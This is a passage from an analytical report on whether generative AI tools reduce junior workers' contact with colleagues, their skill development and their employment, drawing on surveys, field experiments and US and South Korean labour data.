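The developers chose between AI and colleagues based on the kind of knowledge they needed. 71 percent turned to AI to learn how to implement an algorithm, and 60 percent to break a task into parts. But 65 percent turned to colleagues to clarify business logic or requirements, such as which customers qualify for a refund, and half did to find out how something had been done before. These questions, like the one about Leeds, are about one particular organisation. The developers also said that AI tends to give a single tidy answer, while colleagues offer several points of view.

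People still seem to ask each other for institutional knowledge, which is mildly reassuring. General skill may be more at risk, because the online retailer's engineers appeared to learn judgement from colleagues' comments on ordinary code, and people are now taking ordinary technical questions to AI.

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviews with 53 of them, all from August 2025. Claude had become the first place people took questions they used to ask colleagues. The survey doesn't show how many conversations between colleagues disappeared as a result. One employee reported asking far more questions than before, with 80 to 90 percent of them going to Claude, but that share alone doesn't show whether the employee asked colleagues fewer questions.

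Suppose someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week. If she now asks fifty and takes 80 percent of them to Claude, her colleagues still get ten. If she asks twenty and takes the same share to Claude, they get four. The share of questions that go to AI is therefore not enough to tell how much contact with colleagues she has lost.

About half of the interviewed staff said the way their teams worked together hadn't changed. Others said they worked with Claude far more than with any colleague, and one was sad to "need" people less. Anthropic warns that the answers weren't anonymous and that enthusiasts may have been more likely to take part. Its staff also used the tools more heavily than most people did. They had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and newer models can answer many more of the questions staff then saved for each other.

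*The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of developers, is less worrying. It found that communication and collaboration within teams remained largely unchanged with AI use, and that meetings decreased little or not at all. Commercial surveys report much bigger changes. In one by the intelligence-testing company MyIQ, covered in FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, 74 percent of regular AI users said they now ask a chatbot questions they would previously have asked a colleague.

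These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a team can hold the same meetings as before while its members stop asking each other small questions. People also forget informal questions more easily than meetings, so a survey about collaboration may miss the loss.

### When asking a person becomes harder

AI can also make it more awkward to ask a colleague. One Anthropic employee disliked that the common response to a question had become "have you asked Claude?" In Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier*, the economist Thomas Weinandy admitted to being slightly annoyed when people ask simple questions that a quick search could have answered.

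A newcomer who gets such a reply twice may not ask again. Earlier research by Dean Cleavenger and colleagues, cited by Chow and colleagues, found that a workplace's norms about helping had more effect on how readily people asked for help than the task or their self-esteem did. If so, a few impatient seniors could do more than the AI tool to discourage juniors from asking.

Newcomers also differ in whether they prefer to ask colleagues or AI. *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work* describes a study in which Zhao, Corine Boon, Armin Pircher Verdorfer and Deanne den Hartog surveyed more than 400 people several times, all of whom had been with their employer for less than six months. Those who mainly wanted to stand out as competent were more likely to ask colleagues, because a good question also shows initiative, while those who mainly wanted to avoid looking incompetent were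 more likely to ask AI.

Asking AI helped newcomers get their work done faster, while asking colleagues strengthened their ties with others and their sense of belonging. Zhao's account gives no effect sizes, so it's unclear how large either benefit was. The newcomers were new to their employers but not necessarily young, and some may have had years of experience elsewhere.

The finding suggests that AI could widen a gap between confident juniors, who would keep asking colleagues for help and become known to them, and anxious juniors, who would finish their work on time but remain unknown. That depends on whether the anxious juniors would have asked anyone before they had AI, which the study did not settle. If they would have struggled on alone, like many of the call-centre agents, then AI has given them help and taken away little contact with colleagues.

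### The colleagues who used to be asked

Experienced staff notice the change too. One senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that juniors came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI* (Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson, 2026) reports similarly mixed views from interviews with 13 software workers at four companies. A test team leader with fourteen years' experience said that people shared less of what they had learned about code. An intern said that asking AI had replaced asking colleagues for advice and made the work more solitary. Another was pleased to be saving busier people from basic questions.

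Some of those teams had also started to consult AI together. During a discussion, someone would open a chatbot and everyone would talk through its answer. A junior worker in the room can still hear how her senior colleagues judge that answer.

AI tools can make teaching beginners less rewarding. Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work with volunteer mentors on open-source software, which anyone may inspect and modify. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) read three years of messages on the mentors' mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. AI had made some of the work easier by helping mentors prepare introductory material and giving newcomers a quick first check of their code.

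But mentors could no longer tell from a piece of work whether its author understood it. One picked an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found that the person couldn't use Git, a basic tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and received an AI-written reply. Checking took time that mentors would rather have spent teaching. One mentor remembered debugging with a contributor as hard work that taught them both. One organisation withdrew from the programme because it couldn't keep up with the extra work.

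Xing and colleagues did not interview the newcomers, who might have given a different account, and volunteers can quit more easily than paid managers. Still, the study shows how both sides can lose interest in the exchange, because the newcomer needs the mentor less and the mentor gets less satisfaction from helping.

They also show how contact builds a reputation. Mentors who had known an applicant's work for months trusted that person's ability even if AI had written the application. If the insurance analyst's neighbour sees only her finished spreadsheets, he can't vouch for her like this, because he doesn't know how much of the thinking was hers.

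Being open about AI use may not solve this. According to Chow and colleagues, the software company Atlassian found that employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if that colleague disclosed using AI, even when the work was equally good. A junior may therefore have a reason to hide her AI use, and asking a colleague about work that AI helped with could reveal it.

### What people gain by asking less

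Some contact between colleagues is worth losing, because every question interrupts somebody. The retailer's senior engineers wrote fewer programs when they sat with the colleagues they were helping. If AI answers the routine questions, senior staff could have more time for the difficult ones.

Developers' experience of this has been mixed so far. The developers Salomon and colleagues followed reported fewer interruptions and smoother work in the moment. But in the larger survey, only 28 percent agreed that interruptions had fallen, while 32 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral. Developers whose teams had fully built AI into their work were more likely to report a drop. *The Fast and Spurious* found that about three-quarters of frequent AI users did not report that interruptions had decreased. If juniors had mostly stopped asking colleagues questions, more developers would probably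 have noticed a drop, though many other things also interrupt them.

The case for AI is stronger when a junior worker would otherwise have had no help. In the survey by Salomon and colleagues, 62 percent of developers said AI was easier to ask because they didn't have to fear embarrassment. An anxious junior can ask AI the same basic question five times, and may then be able to ask a colleague a better one. Edwige Sacco, who leads workforce innovation at the consulting firm KPMG, told Axios that people use AI to rehearse conversations with others. A junior who does this would talk to colleagues less often but might get more out of each conversation.

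AI may even provide some of the encouragement that colleagues give, though it can't recommend anyone for promotion. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment on developing new products, found that professionals who used AI reported more positive emotions, and suggests that AI can fill part of a teammate's social and motivational role.

Chow and colleagues describe research in which employees who used AI frequently for work tended to be lonelier, sleep worse and drink more. But AI use also made people want company more, and they gave their colleagues more help. So someone who asks fewer questions because of AI might still seek people out by offering to help them. This may be least useful to juniors, who have less help to offer. It's also possible that lonely people turn to AI more, in which case AI didn't cause their isolation.

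It is fairly clear that many workers now take routine technical questions to AI before they try a colleague, and that some senior staff hear from juniors less. None of these researchers counted conversations before and after an office adopted the tools, so we don't know how much contact has been lost. They also didn't check whether people who asked colleagues less were more likely to lose their jobs.

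## Whether AI spreads expertise to juniors or stops them acquiring it

A junior who asks her colleagues for help less often could still learn their methods from an AI tool that has picked them up. Something like this seems to have happened at a large American software company in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT. But a tool that can show her how to do the work can often do it for her, and then she gets less practice.

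### A tool that learned from the best agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. The best agents were better at this partly because they asked more questions before proposing a solution. They would probably have struggled to explain everything else they did well, such as calming an angry customer.

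In the 1980s, a programmer who wanted to copy these agents would have interviewed them, and so could have captured only the rules they were able to state. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes the "expert systems" of that period, which consisted of hundreds or thousands of if-then rules drawn from interviews with experts and had limited commercial success.

The support tool could learn agents' habits without the agents having to describe them. Its developers started with GPT-3, a language model that could already predict the next word in ordinary text, and trained it further on old customer chats. They had records of how long each chat took and whether the agent solved the problem, and they gave extra weight to chats by top performers. If good agents tend to ask whether a payroll error began after a software update, and their chats then go well, a model trained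 on thousands of such chats will tend to suggest the same question when a similar complaint comes up, even if no agent ever noticed the habit.

During a live chat, the tool suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38 percent of them.

Only two people taught the agents to use the tool, so members of the same team got it in different months, and the researchers could compare agents who had it with similar agents who didn't yet. Those with the tool solved 15 percent more problems per hour. The gain was 36 percent for the least skilled fifth of agents, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Separately from skill, the gain also depended on experience. Agents who had been there for less than a month solved 0.7 more problems an hour,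 when the average before the tool arrived was about two, and agents with more than a year's experience gained nothing. New agents with the tool reached 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a randomised experiment with customer-service staff at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, found a similar pattern. Customers' ratings rose most for the agents whose ratings had been lowest, and fell for those whose ratings had been highest.

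### What agents could do when the tool failed

To test whether the new agents were learning or just reading suggestions off a screen, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages, when technical faults cut off the suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. During outages, agents who had been using the tool still finished their chats 15 to 25 percent faster than before they got it. They showed little gain if the outage came a month after they started using the tool and more if it came after three months, which suggests they were learning. The gain appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think these agents learned by trying replies they wouldn't have thought of and seeing how customers reacted.

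But outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. They are also suspiciously large, since the same agents' chats were only 10 to 15 percent shorter when the tool was working. Losing a useful tool shouldn't make anyone faster, so the chats during outages may have been easier. The researchers also knew only how long each of these chats took, not whether the agent had solved the problem. The outages are fairly good evidence that agents' skills didn't collapse, and weaker evidence that their skills improved.

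The agents also got little coaching apart from the tool. Managers met each agent once a week, could review only a few chats, and often just told the agent to be quicker. A junior who sits next to an attentive expert would lose more if a tool replaced that expert.

The evidence on these agents' job security was mixed. Among agents with less than six months' experience, the share who left fell from 25 percent to about 15 percent, although the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay. But the company could also have handled the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer hours of work. Juniors gain most from AI when everyone does the same task, but *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* (Lichtinger) warns against concluding that this makes their jobs safer. In most professions juniors and seniors do different tasks, and AI can do more of the juniors' tasks. Faster learning may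 not protect juniors either. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an economic model to show that a firm can manage with fewer juniors when they qualify sooner.

### Knowledge that leaves no record

Customer support suits this kind of training unusually well because the chat contains the customer's problem and almost everything a good agent does to solve it. The company also knows within an hour or so whether the answer worked.

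When the insurance analyst's neighbour glances at an average and sees that something is off, he leaves no such record, so a model can't learn to do the same. If the company saved every version of its spreadsheets and noted which ones turned out to be wrong, a model could probably learn to spot many bad averages, even though the skill is tacit.

Local exceptions are harder for AI to learn because there are few examples of each. The support tool saved the most time on moderately rare problems, cutting chat time by 14 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the most common problems and 11 percent for the rarest. It made no suggestions on topics with too few past chats. One branch's habit of closing its books early may come up only a few times a year, and a tool that has learned what most branches do could easily treat it as an error. Such habits also change, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues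 note that a model may keep recommending outdated practices from its training data.

Knowledge about people is the least likely to be in a company's files. A colleague at the next desk may know which branch manager's figures to doubt, or who answers the phone but not email. He would be unwise to put his doubts about the manager's figures in writing.

Junior developers still go to colleagues for local knowledge. In 12 of the 13 interviews in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), the questions juniors still took to seniors were about project conventions, business rules and overall system design.

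### Trainees with less to do

The minority of surgical trainees in Beane's study who became competent with the robot had found other ways to practise, which Beane called "shadow learning". They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. They practised on simulators and watched recordings of operations when they were supposed to be learning in the operating theatre. They also took on difficult robotic work with less supervision than the rules required. Beane reported that this left the profession with too few experts and with surgeons who were too specialised.

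The robot took practice away from the trainees, whereas a junior with an AI tool can give up practice without noticing. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that the learner now chooses whether to practise or let the tool do the task, and that the finished work doesn't show which she did. In an office, the choice may not be entirely hers. If her colleagues finish their spreadsheets early with AI, an analyst can't easily spend the whole morning on hers in order to learn.

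### Trials that took the tool away

Some experiments have let people learn with AI and then tested them without it. Yao summarises several of them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran one with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who had an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48 percent better grades on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent lower grades in the exam, which everyone took without AI. Students who had a version that gave hints also did better in practice, and did no worse in the exam.

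Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested 52 software developers, most of them junior, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). The developers had to complete a task with a Python library they had never used, and then take a quiz on the library. Some had an AI assistant for the task. It didn't save them much time, and they averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those without it.

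Developers who asked the assistant to explain things still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug the code scored far lower. But Shen and Tamkin let the developers choose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* measured learning straight after a single task, and people might catch up later. But learners may also lose the will to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people worked on fractions. Just over half had an AI assistant that would give them the answer if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning and set everyone three more problems. The people who had lost the assistant did worse on these than those who had worked alone throughout, and they gave up more often,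 although wrong answers carried no penalty. Some of them may have done worse because they were annoyed at losing the assistant, not because they had lost a skill.

Other trials found that AI helped people learn. Reyes reports a randomised trial in which students who had AI while studying learned more, and still knew more a week later. They had spent less time drafting and more time reading and looking for information. Their essays were hardly better while they had AI, but a week later, without it, they wrote better essays than students who had never had it. The later gains were larger for students who had used AI to explain ideas. Students who had used it to generate text wrote better essays at the time, but the improvement disappeared when they no longer had AI.

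Law students at the University of Minnesota also benefited. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast episode *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz says that students who used AI early in a legal exercise did better later on, even after losing access to it, which surprised him and the other researchers. Midwest Frontier AI points out that all of the roughly 100 students used AI at some stage. Some had it from the outset, while others could use it only to edit their final draft. The trial is therefore better evidence about when to use AI than about whether to use it.

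The results conflict less when you consider what the learner still had to do. A student who asks for an explanation still has to write the essay. Bastani's students could type in a problem and copy the answer, which did nothing to prepare them for the exam.

The customer-support study seems to be an exception, because the agents who copied the most suggestions appeared to learn the most. But an agent who sends a suggested reply still takes part in the conversation, since she reads the customer's problem and sees how the customer responds, whereas a developer who pastes in working code may learn only that it works. Yao mentions a similar case in chess. Players who trained with a computer as their opponent still had to find their own moves, and the training raised their ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

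Restricting how people use an AI tool can also help them learn. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) reports that novices who had to explain AI-written code before accepting it understood it better and lost little of the time saved. But most learners have no such restriction. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) cites a review of 58 studies of AI in programming education, about two-thirds of which reported over-reliance that led to superficial learning.

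### Patent lawyers after three months

The most useful trial for the argument about junior workers took place in law firms, because students and people solving fraction problems for a researcher have little at stake. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and colleagues gave some patent lawyers an AI tool for three months and compared them with lawyers without it. Autor (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, set out the design in advance. The lawyers would draft parts of a patent from an inventor's notes and mark up two sample drafts, and experts would score the work without knowing who had used AI. Lawyers with the tool could also use it in their everyday work.

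The trial involved 133 lawyers at 11 firms, according to the newsletter The Signal. After 90 days, the lawyers with AI wrote drafts that were better by 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move a lawyer from the middle of the group to about the 65th percentile. Juniors gained the most. When the lawyers then did a task without AI, those who had used it earlier still did better, by 0.32 standard deviations.

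The senior lawyers showed a lasting gain, scoring 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors in the comparison group. The juniors showed no gain on average, but a larger share of them did well and a larger share did badly than among juniors who hadn't had AI. Autor and colleagues concluded that the tool had sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. They suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can build their own skills with AI's help.

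If they are right, juniors benefit most from AI while they are using it but learn from it least reliably. The split among juniors is less certain than the overall result, though. The researchers planned to have twice as many lawyers work with AI as without it. If they kept to that ratio, only about 44 worked without it, and only some of those were junior.

Three months is also a short time in a legal career. Yao covers a longer period, using records of 10,419 people who practised between 2018 and 2025 on Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs improved slightly more slowly, by about 6 percent of the average gain. But Yao found no clear slowdown among those who had also qualified for elite contests that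 ban AI.

Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to practise and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. This is a reasonable guess, but the difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant, and it almost disappears under the most pessimistic assumption about who stopped using the site.

Experienced people can lose skill too. Scientific American describes a study of Polish doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies before they got an AI system that flags precancerous growths. They found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it in the three months after. The researchers did not assign the system at random, so something else may have changed, but such a large fall in a short time is a reason not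 to assume that only beginners are at risk.

### Recording what staff know

Some employers have started to collect know-how deliberately rather than waiting for it to turn up in old chats. The need is urgent in Japan, where many skilled workers are close to retirement and there are fewer young people to replace them. Uchihira (2026), in *Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI*, says leading Japanese companies have begun pilot projects that use generative AI to pass on what these workers know.

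Uchihira proposes a framework for such projects, the "GenAI SECI" model, which adapts Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi's well-known 1995 account of knowledge in companies. In that account, people pick up skills by watching and imitating one another (socialisation), put some of what they know into words (externalisation), combine it with other written knowledge (combination), and turn it back into skill by practising (internalisation).

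Uchihira mainly changes the step of putting knowledge into words. Companies used to aim for a complete manual, which took enormous effort and often went unread. Uchihira proposes that they collect fragments instead, such as a maintenance worker's voice message about an odd noise, a photograph of the part, and the sensor readings from that moment. Generative AI would then group the fragments, link them to the relevant manual, and find useful ones when somebody needs them.

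This could capture much of what Uchihira calls latent knowledge, which people don't usually think about but can partly express when they are on the spot or when someone asks. The fact about Leeds is an example. Uchihira doesn't expect to capture the rest, such as the feel of a craftsman's hands. The design also relies on workshops where skilled and unskilled workers discuss the fragments, because Uchihira thinks people have to connect the fragments with their own experience before they can use them. So even in this plan, juniors need time with experienced colleagues. Uchihira gives no results from the pilots, and the system built on the model is unfinished.

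American companies are also collecting know-how to train AI. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) mention in *Expertise capture in workplace AI* that Meta has recorded employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI agents. But they argue that a company can capture know-how without spying on anyone, because workers supply it whenever they correct an AI assistant.

In one of their examples, a support worker rejects the AI assistant's reply and writes her own, granting a customer an exception for hardship. The system logs both replies. A quality team approves hers as a model answer, and the company later uses the pair to train its next assistant. By then nobody can separate her contribution from everyone else's, and deleting the log won't remove it. If she leaves, she keeps her judgement but loses the prompts and examples she has built up, while the company keeps using what it learned from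 her.

The log records that she made an exception but not why, unless she wrote that down. A junior who finds the model answer can copy it for the next customer who sounds similar, but if he asked her, he might find out what would have made her refuse. Similarly, a recording of keystrokes shows what someone changed in a document but not what they checked and decided to leave alone.

### Reasons to keep quiet

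Workers may not want to hand over what they know. The best support agents gained little from the tool trained on their own chats. Bonuses made up an estimated 20 to 40 percent of an agent's pay, and managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that companies commonly raise bonus targets when too many people meet them. A top agent whose chats help others meet the target could therefore end up with a harder one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to pay workers for helping to train AI.

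Ekelhart and colleagues say that workers begin to withhold knowledge when they expect their employer to use their contributions against them. They cite *Labor as Capital* (2026), a working paper by Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li.

Some workers can withhold their knowledge from AI more easily than others. A support agent whose every chat goes into the training data can hold back only by doing her job worse. The insurance analyst's neighbour can avoid writing things down. He might still be happy to tell the analyst about Leeds in person, in which case a junior who talks to him would have an advantage over one who relies on the company's AI. Or he might try to preserve his knowledge by telling no one, which would cut off the junior who used to learn from him.

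Even if workers don't deliberately withhold anything, the supply of good examples could shrink. The top support agents followed the tool's suggestions more and more over time, although the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their work. As a result, they left fewer replies of their own for the next version to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the tool had got worse during the study, but the study covered only the first months of use.

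### Output, skill and knowledge of the organisation

People who cite these studies against each other are often talking about different outcomes. A junior can produce better work with an AI tool but be no more capable without it, and still not know how her company operates.

| Outcome | Who measured it, and how |
|---|---|
| Output with AI | Brynjolfsson and colleagues (problems solved per hour); *Generative AI in Action* (speed and customer ratings); Autor and colleagues (quality of patent drafts); Bastani and colleagues (practice grades); Shen and Tamkin (time taken) |
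| Skill without AI | Brynjolfsson and colleagues (length of chats during outages); Autor and colleagues (a later task without AI); Bastani and colleagues (exam grades); Shen and Tamkin (a quiz); *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (three fraction problems); Reyes (knowledge and essays a week later); Yao (ratings and contest scores) |
| Knowledge of the organisation | Nobody directly; the developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* only said which questions they still took to seniors |

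There is strong evidence, much of it from real workplaces, that AI improves juniors' output. Whether they also become more skilled depends largely on whether they still do the thinking themselves. A manager who judges them only by their finished work may promote the wrong ones or decide that none need training.

The lack of evidence on the last outcome is a serious gap, because the argument is largely about inside knowledge. The gap wouldn't be hard to fill. A company could give an AI tool to a random half of its new analysts and, six months later, ask all of them why a branch might show no claims in March and whom they would call about it.

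## What the employment data show about junior workers

In the United States, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen since late 2022 in the occupations where AI can do the most, while employment of their older colleagues has held up. The fall is mostly because firms are hiring fewer young people. Economists disagree about how much of it AI caused, partly because remote work had spread through largely the same occupations a few years earlier. The employment data don't measure what newly hired analysts know about their employers, and nobody has tested it.

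### A gap in the payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, based on what a language model could do, and divided the ranking into fifths. Brynjolfsson also worked on the customer-support study.

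Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4 percent, so AI has not caused general job losses there. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three.

If each group had started with 100 young workers, the exposed occupations would have 89 by June 2026 and the others would have 110.

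89 ÷ 110 = 0.81, which is 19 percent below

The 19 percent figure is a comparison between two groups, and does not mean that one in five young people in exposed jobs lost them. Young people's total employment fell by roughly 2 percent. The exposed occupations employed about 57 percent of young workers at the start, and their decline reduced the age group's total employment by about 6 percentage points. Growth in the other occupations offset about 4 of those points.

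Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. The gap for the youngest workers was 15 percent in July 2025 by the same calculation, and it keeps widening. Base salaries have changed much less than employment, but the payroll figures for base pay leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of pay in exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use AI in each occupation. Anthropic sorts conversations with its Claude models by whether the person hands over a task or uses Claude to learn, or to check or improve their own work. It is automation if the insurance analyst tells the tool to clean the file, and complementary use if she asks it to help her work out why an average looks odd.

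Employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where the use of AI for automation was one standard deviation higher. The association was weaker for people in their late twenties and close to zero for those over 40. Use of AI to complement workers had no detectable association with the youngest workers' employment, and was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40.

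Young workers have been hurt mainly in occupations where people hand tasks to Claude. This is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, because it is hard to see why high interest rates, for example, would produce that pattern. But those occupations may differ in other ways too. For instance, employers might already have regarded the work as easy to outsource.

### Firms that set out to use AI

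ADP removes firms' identities from its records, so nobody can check which of them had adopted AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, updated May 2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger combined LinkedIn résumés with job advertisements for about 281,000 American firms. They identified a firm as an adopter if it tried to recruit a "GenAI integrator", meaning someone who would build generative AI into the firm's work.

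A keyword search for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM" narrowed nearly 199 million advertisements to about 600,000. A language model then identified roughly 132,000 of those as advertisements for integrators. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had placed at least one of these. They made up 3.7 percent of the firms but had 16 percent of the jobs. This method misses firms where staff began using ChatGPT on their own. If those firms also hired fewer juniors, the estimates will be too small.

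From 2015 to 2022, employment in entry-level and junior posts followed the same path at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. Adopters began to fall behind in the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters their junior employment was about 9 percent lower than if it had kept pace with other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so.

Adopters could have been in some kind of trouble that had nothing to do with AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore also compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, which removes anything that affected both equally:

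effect = (change in juniors − change in seniors) at adopters − (change in juniors − change in seniors) at other firms

This also gave a fall of about 9 percent. At adopters, the number of juniors in highly exposed occupations fell by about 7 percent relative to juniors in the least exposed ones, while the number of seniors in exposed occupations kept growing. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' job advertisements for juniors, but not in those for seniors.

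The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers were anticipating later automation. If a manager expects software to do a junior's job in two years, not hiring anyone now is cheaper than laying someone off later. Young people could then miss out on jobs that AI can't yet do, and hiring might recover if managers had expected too much of AI. The data don't allow a direct test of this explanation.

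An early start could also mean that something else caused the decline. But when Hosseini and Lichtinger lined firms up by the date each first advertised for an integrator, junior employment began to fall about two quarters after that date and was down 8 percent after eight quarters. An event that hit every firm at once, such as a rise in interest rates, would not easily produce that pattern.

### Fewer hires and fewer departures

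In the payroll records, the rate at which firms hired young people into exposed occupations fell behind the rate for other occupations after 2022. The share of young workers leaving their jobs fell in both groups, and at least as much in the exposed one. If firms had been pushing young people out of exposed jobs, that share should have risen there. The two studies agree on this pattern of weaker hiring without more departures, which is the most important finding for the argument about job security.

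Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms that adopted AI with other firms. They found that each adopter hired on average 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than expected from this comparison, while 1.1 fewer juniors left.

net effect on the number of juniors = −4.0 + 1.1 = −2.9 a quarter

They describe the drop in hiring as about 80 percent, which is probably far too high. They divide the drop by an average of 5.06 junior hires a quarter, which seems to cover all firms, but adopters are much bigger than other firms. Adopters hired about 30 people a quarter over the whole period, about half of whom were juniors, so the drop was probably closer to 25 percent. The rise in promotions that Garicano mentioned is real but tiny, at about one extra promotion a quarter for every 3,000 juniors.

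The clearest harm so far is to people looking for a first job. Juniors who already have one are not necessarily safer than before. Firms that adopted AI lost about 12 juniors a quarter on average. With 9 percent fewer juniors, about 1.1 fewer would leave each quarter even if each junior were as likely to leave as before.

A bigger difficulty is that separations include resignations, and neither study distinguishes these from layoffs. When there are few openings elsewhere, fewer people resign, which can hide a rise in layoffs. For example, a firm with 100 juniors might have 15 resignations and 3 layoffs in an ordinary year, then 9 resignations and 6 layoffs the next. Its separations would fall from 18 to 15 even though layoffs had doubled.

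Unemployment insurance claims are more informative about layoffs, because people who resign generally can't collect benefits. Hyman and colleagues examined these claims in California in a 2026 report for the California Policy Lab. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the result as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs. The finding is a reason to keep watching layoffs, but it doesn't show that junior workers are being laid off at higher rates, because the workers in question were not necessarily young.

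### Young Koreans are also leaving jobs

South Korea is an exception to the pattern in which hiring falls but departures don't rise. The Bank of Korea reported in August 2026 that people aged 15 to 29 held 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than four years earlier. Prokerala's *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026) reports that 268,000 of the lost jobs, or 94 percent, were in industries highly exposed to AI. Youth employment fell by 31.4 percent in information services and by 16.6 percent in computer programming. People in their fifties gained 230,000 jobs over the same period, 173,000 of them in exposed industries.

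*AI 시대, 먼저 사라진 청년 일자리* (Hong, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the bank found fewer young people entering work and more leaving it. The bank said that some of those who left exposed industries became unemployed rather than moving to better jobs. This is the most direct evidence so far that young people in exposed work are finding it harder to stay employed, although the bank did not establish that AI was the reason they left.

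The headline figure overstates the problem because South Korea's youth population is shrinking, so some youth jobs would have been lost anyway. Prokerala reports that average unemployment among young graduates fell from 8.2 percent in 2019–2022 to 7 percent after 2022. It fell further among less educated young people, from 8 to 5.4 percent, so graduates fared worse by comparison.

The bank doesn't think AI is the main cause. Oh Sam-il, who leads its employment research, said it was more reasonable to see AI as speeding up or amplifying changes in hiring that were already under way. The bank listed other causes, including a correction after firms overhired in the pandemic, a growing preference for experienced recruits, and remote work. As in the American payroll data, the effect depended on how people used AI. Xinhua's *AI proliferation threatens S. Korean youth jobs, central bank report warns*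 (2026) reports that youth employment fell severely in industries that used AI to replace human tasks, but that the harm was limited where AI assisted people.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and education

American researchers have tested several of these explanations on the payroll data. They compared employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed, then repeated the comparison after adjusting for other differences between the occupations. They included only firms they could follow back to 2018, so the gap differs slightly from the 19 percent.

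| What the comparison allows for | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower |
| Remote work | 15 points lower |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points lower (weak evidence) |
| All three together | 8 points lower (could be chance) |

In the payroll study, accounting for sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference to the findings. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that AI adopters had cut junior jobs more than other firms after unexpected rate rises between 2015 and 2021. Neither test is perfect. The payroll study's measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss the effect of the 2022 rises on office work.

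The pandemic matters more. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations held up much better than in the least exposed ones in 2020, when many exposed jobs could move online. The relative position of the exposed occupations rose by about 13 points from its 2018–2019 level, and has since fallen by about 30:

30 points of decline = 13 that undid the pandemic gain + 17 below the old level

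The exposed occupations had returned to roughly their old relative position by November 2022. If firms had only been correcting for a pandemic boom, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations doesn't change the result much. However, the decline had already begun when ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't have started it.

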